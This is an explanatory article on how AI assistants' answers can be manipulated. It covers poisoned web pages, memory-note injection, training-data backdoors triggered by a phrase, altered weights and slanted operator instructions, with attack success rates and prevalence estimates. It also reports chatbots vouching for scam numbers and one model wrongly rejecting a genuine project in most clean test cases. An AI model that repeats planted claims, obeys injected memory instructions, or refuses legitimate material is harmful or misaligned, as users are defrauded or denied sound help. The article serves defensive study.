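# How Far to Trust AI Answers When the System Can Be Manipulated

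## Trust, reliance and the difference between error and manipulation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results, answer questions in ordinary language, and many people act on the answers without looking further. Some answers are wrong by accident, while others are wrong or slanted because someone with something to gain altered the text a system learns from, the instructions it runs under, the web pages it reads or the notes it keeps about a user. Security researchers study how such attacks work and how to block them. Users have to decide how far to rely on an answer when an attack is possible and nothing on the screen would reveal it. Work on that problem draws on computer security, the psychology of trust between people, and older research into how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators use automatic equipment.

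Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant for a supplier's support telephone number. The assistant gives a number that a fraudster planted on web pages where assistants were likely to pick it up. The fraudster answers the call in the supplier's name, and within a few minutes the employee may have read out account details or approved a payment. Nothing in the reply would have alerted the employee. It was short and fluent, and the assistant may well have answered hundreds of other routine questions correctly.

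Frauds of this kind already happen. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how Marcia Hannon had to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for six elderly travellers. The number on their tickets no longer worked, and the airline's chat queue had 47 people ahead of her and was not moving. She searched Google and called the number it displayed. The man who answered emailed her a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo. She signed it, and an online marketplace with no link to the airline charged her card $4,500. She did not lose the money because American Express had flagged the charge as suspicious. *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, had already recorded financial losses from the same kind of fraud.

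### How an assistant produces an answer

The reply that the employee reads depends on several components, often controlled by different people. The main one is a trained model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and writes its reply a fragment at a time. The company that makes the model is called the provider, and the business that builds a service on it is called the operator. The operator adds written instructions about tone, permitted subjects or preferred sources, which the user normally does not see. Because the model's training ended at some past date, the system often runs a search when a question comes in and adds the retrieved pages to the model's input. Many assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations, called memory, which the system adds to later ones. The model composes its reply from all of this, and an app or web page displays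 it, sometimes with links to a few sources. The employee sees only the display, though a false number could have entered at any point.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust here means a user's expectation that a system's answers are good enough to act on. Reliance is acting on an answer, whether or not the user trusts it. Trustworthiness is whatever property of the system would make the user's trust correct.

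Any of these can be present without the others. The employee who dials the fraudster's number trusts the assistant and relies on it, but the trust is misplaced. A colleague who trusts the assistant just as much might dial the number on an old invoice instead, because the invoice was lying on the desk, and so trust the assistant without relying on it. Hannon's case shows that reliance can depend little on trust. She had run out of other ways to reach the airline, whatever she thought of Google's answers.

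The standard account of why one party trusts another comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. This makes trust an intention, which is closer to action than an attitude is. The paper also distinguishes trust from behaviour that resembles it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, or because he has no alternative. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees may know that their boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, but that does not make them willing to bring it.

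In this model, people's trust in another party depends on how they perceive its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a person may deserve trust with an analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues argued that the three can vary independently, giving the example of a junior employee choosing a mentor. A brilliant, principled manager with no attachment to the employee might use the employee's admission of mistakes to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A devoted mentor who does not know how the company works could wreck the employee's career while trying to help.

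The model of trust between people applies only to parties that the truster perceives as acting with a will of their own, and it is doubtful that an AI assistant fits that description. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automatic equipment, adapted the model by replacing ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended). The review argued that automation has no intentions of its own but reflects those of the people who designed it for a purpose.

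That answer works better for an autopilot than for an assistant that reads the open web, because people other than the designers can shape the assistant's output to serve their own intentions. When the employee receives the fraudster's number, the provider may have had good intentions and built the system well. The search found pages about the supplier, and the model summarised them accurately. Performance and process look fine by any ordinary measure, but the answer still serves the fraudster's purpose. In early persuasion research cited by Mayer and colleagues, a speaker's trustworthiness was assessed by whether the speaker had a motive to lie. With an assistant, we have to ask that about everyone who could have altered what it reads.

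Lee and See also call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it leads to misuse, or overreliance. Distrust is trust that falls short of that capability, and it leads to disuse, or underreliance. Their example of overreliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. For underreliance, they describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Because both failures do harm, distrusting all AI answers does not solve the problem of manipulation.

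Their account adds two refinements that matter for assistants. Trust has functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the whole system, and temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability from moment to moment. An employee who has watched an assistant draft good letters for a year has learned how well it drafts letters, but very little about whether it gives correct telephone numbers, and nothing about how it will handle a page that a fraudster published last week.

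Matching trust to capability still leaves out the stakes. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested how well AI models decide when to depend on imperfect partners, and scored each decision by its expected loss, including the burden of checking. By that standard, good work from a reliable partner may still need a check if a mistake would be very harmful, and checking an unreliable partner is a waste if the result could not change what one does next. The same standard suits a person deciding whether to rely on an assistant. Calibrated reliance therefore means relying on answers as much as their actual reliability and the stakes warrant. A wrong number for a pizzeria wastes a minute, but the employee's call may end in a payment, so the same assistant deserves less reliance there, even if its error rate is the same.

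People do some of this unprompted. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people in German-speaking countries about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce without anyone intending it. About half of those who used such models said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31% described a significant loss. About 11% said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation. One gave the assistant full trust where a mistake would not matter and "more like 70-80%" where the answer had to be correct. These habits are self-reported, and actual behaviour may be laxer. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The survey also asked only about accidental errors. Experience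 can teach people where an assistant tends to make mistakes, but a fraudster may target questions it usually answers correctly.

### Where errors fall

Ordinary errors occur where the system is weak, for example because the training data on a subject was thin, the facts have changed since training, or the search turned up a poor page. Telephone numbers are a weak spot even when no fraudster is involved. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a study by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, put 178 questions about brands to seven AI models and found that only 64% of the numbers matched the brand's own customer service page. The least accurate model scored 68%, which is higher than the overall rate, so the overall rate may count cases in which a model gave no number. Many of the sources the models cited were third-party directories, where numbers go out of date. Since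 ordinary errors like these are common, a wrong number is weak evidence that someone manipulated the system.

Manipulation is a deliberate change, hidden from the user, that makes a system's answers serve someone else's aim. A system changed in this way is compromised, even if most of its answers remain as good as before. Errors caused by manipulation occur where somebody gains from them. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes how three security researchers built a system to detect planted call-centre numbers in the material that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI answers draw on. They found active campaigns against 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. There is no reason to think that AI models are unusually error-prone about Lufthansa or Chase. People who ring an airline or a bank often expect to pay for something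 or to prove who they are, which makes their calls worth intercepting.

The two patterns overlap, because an attacker also prefers an easy target. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a shopping test in which scam sites were most likely to displace the real shops of smaller brands, and questions about a brand's regional website drew risky answers more often than other questions did. Presumably a false page about a small brand has less genuine material to compete with. The supplier in the telephone example is probably a similar case, too obscure for the assistant to have much good information about it but handling payments large enough to attract a thief.

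The harm an answer causes also does not show whether it was an error or the result of manipulation. Willison (2024) recorded the case of a man who found a suspicious number for Facebook support through a Google search and asked Meta's own chatbot whether it was genuine. The chatbot said it was, but the number belonged to a scammer. Willison attributed the reply to hallucination, and on that reading the chatbot helped the scammer without anyone having tampered with it. Conversely, a manipulated answer can be true. An assistant might recommend a competent supplier because that supplier had secretly paid for the mention, even though every statement in the answer was accurate. Manipulation also involves secrecy by definition, so an airline's chatbot that openly offers only the airline's own flights is biased but not manipulative.

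The difference between error and manipulation matters even if the victim loses the same money either way, because it changes what the user should expect next. A phone number that is wrong by accident usually leads to a dead line, an old switchboard or a puzzled stranger, so the caller notices and tries again. A planted number leads to someone who is waiting for the call and has practised it. The call centres that the Israeli researchers uncovered sounded professional and offered help with legitimate tasks, at prices far above the official ones. Accidental errors also tend to differ from one source to another, whereas a campaign repeats the same false number in many places, so several sources appear to confirm it.

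The companies' responses show how easily manipulation gets treated as error. According to Globes, OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible" on the grounds that a model's responses vary from one query to the next. Google ruled reports of misleading AI answers out of scope for the programme that rewards people for finding security flaws. Variation between queries describes random error, but it is a weak reply to documented evidence that someone is planting numbers, since a fraudster profits even if the false number appears only some of the time. Google does act against fraud in its search results, and Bawa and Parakh write in *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams* that its systems detect and block hundreds of millions of scam results every day. That figure counts only what Google caught, and a user would need to know how much got through.

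### What an accuracy score leaves open

Providers and researchers usually summarise a system's reliability as an accuracy score, the share of test questions it answers correctly. Suppose an assistant answers 950 of 1,000 ordinary test questions correctly, scoring 95%, and a fraudster then changes its answer to a question about the supplier's support number. The score stays at 95% if that question is not in the test, and drops only to 94.9% if it is and the assistant used to get it right. But for the employee who asks that question, the chance of a correct answer has fallen from about 95% to almost zero.

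An accuracy score is an average, and it predicts the next answer well only if the next question resembles the test questions in every way that affects accuracy. For ordinary errors, a tester can come close to this by choosing questions of the right kind and difficulty. With manipulation, accuracy also depends on whether someone would profit from a false answer, and a test of ordinary questions does not sample for that. The score also describes the system on the day of the test, and a fraudster can publish a page the day after. Finally, the score counts the dead phone line and the fraudster's call centre as one error each, and it counts the secretly paid recommendation as a correct answer.

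Accuracy scores are still useful to the employee. A low score is reason enough to look the number up elsewhere, whether or not anyone is attacking the system. When nobody would profit from a false answer, as with converting a recipe to metric units, a good score on similar questions is almost all a user needs. The supplier's telephone number is different because someone could profit from a false answer, and whether that person can plant one depends on what the assistant reads and who can change it.

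## Finding where an answer could have been altered

Someone could have altered the supplier's telephone number in any of six places: the text on which the provider trained the model, the model's weights (the billions of numbers that hold what it learned from that text), the operator's instructions, the web pages and documents the system retrieves, its stored memory, and the software that displays the reply. Anyone with a forum account can change some of these, while changing others requires a job at the provider or a break-in. More people can change retrieved pages than anything else on the list, so those pages are the natural place to start.

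### Retrieved pages and documents

Anyone who can publish a web page, edit a wiki or post a comment can change what an AI assistant reads when it searches the web. To affect the answer, according to *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026), the page must rank high enough for the system to retrieve it, and the model must then use its content. Marketers already write pages with AI systems in mind, a practice they call generative engine optimization. Much of it is honest, such as giving a page a clearer structure, but it is also used to promote false claims. In a Chinese television demonstration described in Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026), an industry insider generated more than ten fake articles about an invented fitness wristband, and two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days.

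Most laboratory tests assume the system will retrieve the planted page and measure only what the model does with it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured both steps in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They studied deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a report with citations. They gave three openly available systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics, from antivirus software to cancelling a broadband contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where anyone can post. The same few pages also kept appearing for differently worded questions, so an attacker would not need to guess a user's wording.

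For each system and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most often and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to its search snippet, the short extract shown under a search result. They altered the results on their way to the system, so nothing false went onto the live web. The altered page came up in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs named the invented product or business. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a user who asks about a targeted topic gets a report naming it. That chance is about 37% for STORM (0.762 × 0.486) and ranges from 22% to 37% across the three systems. The paper's abstract gives only the 38% to 51% range and omits that it covers only runs in which the altered page came up.

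Planted text could alter a report even when it was a small part of a long page. In one test, the systems read whole Reddit threads, with about 130 words added at the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted text made up at most 4% of what they retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the invented entity. The topic mattered more than the length of the page. When the systems retrieved the altered page, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside-assistance company, depending on the system, but no more than 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. In a later run of 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that does not exist.

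All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on commercial products without publishing false text that real users might find, so they only counted the sources those products cite. Google's Gemini Deep Research drew 12.1% of its citations from user-written sites, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Gemini therefore looks more exposed, but the study did not measure how often 13 words would change its reports.

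Changing one web page can make an AI's answer false even when its other sources have not been altered. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested this with 247 questions, each with five web pages to answer from. They rewrote one page to carry a false claim and left the other four alone. Three models whose weights anyone can download, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout, then wrote the answers. The average attack success rate was 55.7%. This is not exactly the share of false answers, because an answer that hedged the claim or set it beside the truth counted as half a success. With the original pages, and the same half marks for partly correct answers, the models had scored between 82% and 89% for accuracy.

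However, only 17% of the questions led all three models to assert the false claim outright. The setting was also artificial, since a search of the open web can draw on far more than five pages. In a company test described in Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, planted pages produced exactly the attacker's answer for about 80% of queries under controlled conditions, and for nearly one in four when the collection also held more than 100,000 clean documents. Adding clean documents therefore helps, but less than their share of the collection would suggest.

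The choice of model makes an even bigger difference. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, gave 13 models the same 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced between one and three of the search results with planted ones. They counted how often each model recommended the attacker's product. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of the attacked cases, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%. A provider's name is a poor guide to how well a model resists manipulation, because Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company as Sonnet, recommended the product in 12.5% of cases. An operator who moves a service to a cheaper model may therefore change how easily it can be manipulated without changing anything users can see.

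Resistance also brought false alarms. In a side test of add-on skills for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a genuine open-source project, in 8 of 10 cases that contained no attack.

Chen and colleagues also compared ways of deceiving a model and found that false evidence worked much better than prompt injection, where a system treats text in its source material as an instruction. This is a little surprising, because security discussions often centre on prompt injection. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review of medical uses, considers it often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that retrieve documents. Hidden instructions to recommend a product worked in only 0.3% of cases across the 13 models. Several planted pages that seemed to agree independently succeeded 24.8% of the time, and a fake authority backed by a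 review and a forum post that cited it succeeded 37.2% of the time. Adding different-looking sources raised the success rate, but repeating one source did not. In 15% of the cases where the chain of citations failed to win a recommendation, the answer still moved clearly towards the attacker's aim.

These experiments ran in the researchers' own software, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the search engine would return the planted page. An older conference paper, *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), tested live products. It showed on Bing and Perplexity that crafted website content could get an AI search engine to promote the attacker's products and discredit competitors. Both services may have changed since, so the paper is better evidence that commercial search can be vulnerable than of how vulnerable it is today.

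Different people can attack an assistant that reads a company's own files. Colleagues can edit a shared document, and a supplier, or someone posing as one, can email an invoice that the assistant will later find. A false document in these files reaches only the people whose assistant searches them, while a public page can reach users of several assistants at once. Zhang and colleagues found 37 user-written pages that both STORM and Co-STORM retrieved repeatedly.

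A planted page works for as long as it stays online and search engines return it. The Cornell researchers did not measure how long planted comments would survive moderators, but they note that one editor's hundreds of invented articles about Russian history stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade. Many assistants link to their sources, so a reader can often trace a claim to the page it came from. With the short planted text, Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it, and OmniThink did so 60% of the time. A reader who follows the link may still find only a long discussion with one more enthusiastic comment in it, and no way to tell from the link who wrote the comment or why.

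### Stored memory

If an assistant has stored memory, a single bad page can affect its answers months later. Suppose the employee asks an assistant in March to summarise a page comparing office suppliers, and text planted there gets the assistant to save a note that one supplier is especially reliable. When the employee asks for a recommendation in June, the assistant adds the note to its input as though the employee had expressed a preference. By then the page may have disappeared.

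Microsoft (2026) warned of a growing number of attempts to alter AI assistants' memory for promotional purposes, some through the "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. An attacker only has to get the assistant to process the attacker's text once, and doesn't need access to the user's account. AgentPoison (2024), cited by Chen and colleagues, had already shown the general weakness by corrupting AI agents through their long-term memory or document store.

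A false note usually affects one user, or one team if its members share a workspace, and it stays until somebody deletes it. A later answer that draws on the note may include no link, because the system did not look anything up. But some products let users read their saved notes, and an unfamiliar note favouring a company is about as clear a trace as any on this list.

### Training data

Providers gather much of their training text from the public web, so someone who posts a comment today might also influence a model trained next year. For that to happen, the comment has to be online when the provider collects the data, get through the provider's filters, and affect the model despite being a tiny part of the training data.

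Earlier research expressed the amount of poisoned training data as a percentage, which made large models look hard to poison. One study assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred documents were enough. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text to create a backdoor, which is altered behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The trigger here was a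 phrase that made the model write gibberish.

Inserting 100 poisoned documents into the training data failed to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The models wrote coherently when the trigger phrase was absent, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the backdoor unless it happened to include that phrase.

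The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data meant to make the models obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The result held even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000.

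The study undermines the assumption that a huge training set protects a model by diluting malicious text. It does not show that 250 web pages can make a current assistant give out a fraudster's number. The backdoor in the study produced gibberish, which is easy to notice, whereas a fraudster would want the supplier's name to trigger a plausible false number. The study did not attempt this, nor did it test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that every commercial assistant goes through. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

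A medical study published in January 2025 comes closer to the falsehoods that users worry about. Eric Oermann's team at NYU Langone added AI-written medical misinformation to the Pile, a public dataset widely used for training. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%), and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The attack needed no trigger. Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the damage, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) also reports unchanged scores.

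A rise of 4.8% is modest, and the experiment does not show that ChatGPT or Gemini has learned poisoned vaccine advice. Their providers choose and filter their own data, train the models further, and often let them read web pages before answering. The unchanged benchmark scores are probably more important for users than the size of the rise.

A change made through training data lasts as long as the model stays in service, and it may pass to a successor trained on the same text. Taking down the original page doesn't correct models that have already learned from it. The change could reach every user of every service built on the model, yet it leaves no visible trace, because an assistant answering from training alone shows no source. If the user asks for one, the assistant may offer a page that had nothing to do with the answer. The attacker has to wait for the next model to come out, which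 makes this route unattractive to someone running a call centre, whose number may be dead by then. It would better suit a patient attacker, such as one who wants to shift what models write about a vaccine or a government.

### Model weights

Someone who can edit a model's weights can change its answers directly, without waiting for training data to take effect. At a large provider, only a few employees, or an intruder with similar access, can do this. If a model is publicly downloadable, anyone can alter a copy and upload it under a name that looks official. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes an altered model that its makers put up for download to show that users could be fooled this way.

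The alteration can be narrow. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts into a model and found that the falsehoods also spread to its answers on related questions. As with poisoned training data, someone chatting with the altered model would have no evidence of the change. The organisation running the model can compare its file with the original developer's published fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. This check detects a copy that was tampered with after release, but not a model that was already compromised when its developer released it.

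Very few people have access to the weights of a well-known commercial assistant, so altered weights are probably the least likely cause of a false telephone number for its users. The possibility deserves more thought at a hospital or firm that runs a downloaded model, especially if nobody remembers where the copy came from.

### The operator's instructions

Operators need no special technique to slant an answer, because assistants are designed to follow their instructions. A travel site can tell its assistant to mention partner hotels first. If the site does not tell its users about this instruction, the assistant has a hidden incentive. An employee, a contractor or an intruder who can edit the instructions could do the same. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes two threats in medicine. An attacker can retrain the model or change only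 the text that accompanies the user's question.

Well-meant instructions also affect how easily others can manipulate the answers. Chen and colleagues gave three of their models standard security instructions about checking sources, which made the attacks less successful but did not stop them all. They then ran the same three models inside the OpenClaw software with its default settings. Two became harder to manipulate, but Gemini 3 Flash became considerably more likely to accept claims from a page posing as an official institution. A model's score in one service therefore may not hold in another.

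A change to the instructions a company gives the model immediately affects everyone who uses that company's service, and it lasts until someone edits the instructions again. It doesn't affect people who use the same model through another company's service. Users can rarely read the instructions, so the evidence they see is mostly indirect, such as a preference for certain brands that persists however they word the question.

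### The software that displays the answer

The reply can still change after the model writes it. The operator's app controls how the text is displayed, which links are included and what appears beside it. On the user's computer, a browser extension with permission to alter web pages could replace a telephone number in an AI answer just as it could on a bank's website. Such tampering is an ordinary computer security problem and does not involve manipulating the AI, which may be why researchers who study poisoned answers give it little attention.

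A malicious browser extension affects only the devices it is installed on, and only until the user removes it, while a change in the operator's app can reach every user. Opening the same conversation on a clean device can help show where the alteration happened. If it happened on the original device, the clean one will show the original text. If it happened on the app's servers, both devices will show the same altered answer.

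### Applying the list to one assistant

Not every assistant has all of these points. If a model runs on a laptop with no internet connection and no memory, its answers could be altered only through its training, its weights, the instructions and files its owner has added, or the laptop's own software. The employee's assistant probably has all six, but some are more likely sources of a fraudster's telephone number than others. Planting the number on web pages takes little money or time, especially when the supplier is obscure, so if the answer shows links, the employee should check the linked pages first. If an assistant keeps favouring the same supplier without citing anything, there is more reason to check its memory and, if that is clean, to consider the operator's instructions.

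| Point, and when it matters | Who can change it | What they can change | How long it lasts | Whom it reaches | What the user could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved pages and documents**, if the assistant searches the web or reads files | Anyone who can publish, edit or comment; for private files, anyone who can add or send one | Facts and recommendations on the subjects the page covers | Until the page or file is gone and the search stops returning it | Anyone whose question brings it up, sometimes in several assistants | Often a link to the source |
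| **Stored memory**, if the assistant keeps notes between conversations | Anyone whose text the assistant processes for the user, if it saves a note from it | Later recommendations and preferences | Until somebody deletes the note | Usually one user, or a team that shares a workspace | An unfamiliar note, if the product shows its memory |
| **Training data**, for every model | Anyone whose text the provider collects; people who prepare data for the provider | General claims about a subject, or behaviour tied to a trigger | As long as the model is in use, perhaps longer | Potentially every user of the model; with a backdoor, those whose input contains the trigger | Nothing |
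| **Model weights**, for every model, but especially a downloaded copy | Provider staff, intruders, or whoever altered and re-uploaded the copy | Single facts or general behaviour | Until the operator replaces the model | Everyone who uses that copy | Nothing in the answer; the operator can compare the file with the original |
| **Operator's instructions**, in almost every service | The operator, its staff and contractors, or an intruder | Preferred products and sources, tone, omissions | Until someone edits them | Everyone who uses that service | Rarely more than a persistent slant |
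| **Display software**, in every service | The app's maker; on the user's device, an extension or malicious program | Any word, number or link on the screen | Until someone repairs the app or removes the program | One device, or everyone who uses the app | Different text on another device, if the change is local |

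## Estimating how often answers are manipulated in practice

To judge how likely it is that the number on the screen belongs to a fraudster, the employee would need to know the prevalence of manipulation, which is the share of answers of a given kind that someone has manipulated. Knowing where someone could have altered an answer is not enough. Companies, journalists and researchers published many alarming percentages on the subject in 2025 and 2026, but most of them measure something other than prevalence.

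### What an estimate needs

An estimate has to cover one defined kind of question, such as requests for a company's support number, because a single rate for all questions would mix recipe conversions with bank logins and not describe either accurately. A tester then has to ask many questions of that kind and count every answer, including the correct ones. The hardest step is showing that a bad answer came from manipulation rather than ordinary error.

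Seer Interactive counted the wrong telephone numbers in its test, but outdated directories could explain many of them. Finding the manipulated share would require calling the wrong numbers or comparing them with a list of numbers that fraudsters use. The Israeli researchers who detected the planted support numbers presumably have such a list, but Globes reports no such comparison.

The test also has to be large, because manipulation may be rare. If a tester checks 300 answers and finds none manipulated, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. (At 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers checked.) For a bank whose customers ask an assistant a million questions a year, 1% would be 10,000 manipulated answers.

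### Counts of attempts

Microsoft's February 2026 warning about AI memory is based on a count of attempts to manipulate assistants. Its researchers searched 60 days of email traffic for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. They found over 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to make the assistant favour the company, for example by telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products.

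Microsoft did not report how many people clicked these links, how many assistants saved the note, or whether any later answer changed. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count of links may also be too low, because it covers links that passed through email, while many of the buttons are on websites, and free tools let any site add one. Microsoft sells the security software that its report recommends for finding the links, so it gains if customers take the threat seriously. Even so, the finding shows that ordinary companies, not only criminals, try to alter assistants' memory.

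The campaigns that plant false support numbers are a similar case. The Israeli researchers counted 374 targeted brands, regardless of how often assistants give out the false numbers, if they do at all. According to Globes, the attackers publish thousands of new posts every day, some of them on government and university websites, and archived copies keep the numbers available after a site removes the original. Automated posting costs almost nothing, so this could be profitable even if very few answers changed.

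Larger payments are slightly better evidence that somebody expects results. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website posing as an American think tank that published more than half a million words in nine days, apparently to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. A researcher at the Quincy Institute traced the site to an advertising firm that had received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. In China, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package from a firm that optimises content for AI answers. The example given was a request for recommended boiler brands. Neither article reports how many answers changed. Buyers can also be wrong about what they are getting, and people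 who run influence campaigns have a reason to exaggerate their success to their clients.

### Shopping and login pages

*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports a study by Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits. In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, requesting online shops, alternative sellers and regional websites, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of the answers containing a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% gave the link without comment, and 9% warned the shopper away. So about 5% of all the answers recommended a risky site (0.57 × 0.09).

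Podqi has a business interest in finding many "risky" sites, and it defined the term broadly enough to include shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address may have nobody behind it yet, although a fraudster could buy it later and benefit if assistants keep recommending it. The chatbots also invented regional shops for brands that had none, which is error rather than manipulation. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were genuine, which could be either manipulation or error. Neither Antipov nor Landymore gives the share of each category, so the 5% can't be divided into manipulation and error.

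The rate also depended heavily on the question and the date. It was 16% for questions about regional sites and international delivery, and about twice as high for small brands as for large ones. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds, both in September, so a figure like this goes out of date within weeks. The companies may have fixed something, or the search results may have changed.

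Even when a site is plainly fraudulent, it is hard to tell why an assistant recommended it. Android Authority reported that ChatGPT's shopping results had included copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand that no longer operated as an independent retailer. Researchers suspected that scammers had poisoned the AI's sources. But with the real shop gone, a convincing copy might reach the top of the results even if its makers had not tried to manipulate AI assistants.

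*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (Netcraft, 2026) comes closest to a usable estimate. Netcraft, which sells brands protection against online fraud, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers, using questions like those customers ask. In June 2026, about 50 of 2,905 answers (1.7%) contained a malicious link. Answers usually included several links, so only 0.28% of the 20,706 links were malicious. In one case, the first link in Copilot's reply led to a fake Wells Fargo login page.

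Netcraft counted only links to live sites that attackers controlled, which excluded most harmless mistakes. Its 2025 research had mainly found addresses that models had made up and nobody was using. It remains uncertain whether the attackers did anything to reach the assistants. A criminal may build a fake login page for victims of an email scam, and an assistant may then find it in a search. The assistant's answer still serves the criminal's aim, but the criminal made no separate effort to bring it about. This distinction makes no difference to a customer who types in a password, but it matters for forecasting the rate, because criminals who have only just begun to target assistants can be expected to get better at it.

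### Cases where the cause is known

Some answers were certainly manipulated, because the person responsible admitted it or left a clear trail. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, published a page on his own website claiming that he was the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, and several major AI search tools repeated it. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* links the stunt to a growing industry that sells the same technique to businesses.

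Germain's experiment shows causation more clearly than any of the large tests, because he invented the claim and then saw AI answers repeat it. But it is almost no help in estimating how often answers are manipulated, because hardly anyone asks which journalist eats the most hot dogs, and no other page contradicted his. Google responded that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free". That figure doesn't provide the rate either, because it is unclear whether the 1% refers to sources, answers or questions, and who decides what counts as spam. If it refers to answers, 1% of the AI Overviews that Google shows in a day would be a very large number.

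Strangers can do the same to a question that people actually ask. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes how Reddit users who post nonsense for AI systems to absorb got DuckDuckGo's search summary to include the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026. The summary has apparently been corrected, but nobody seems to have counted how many users saw the false version.

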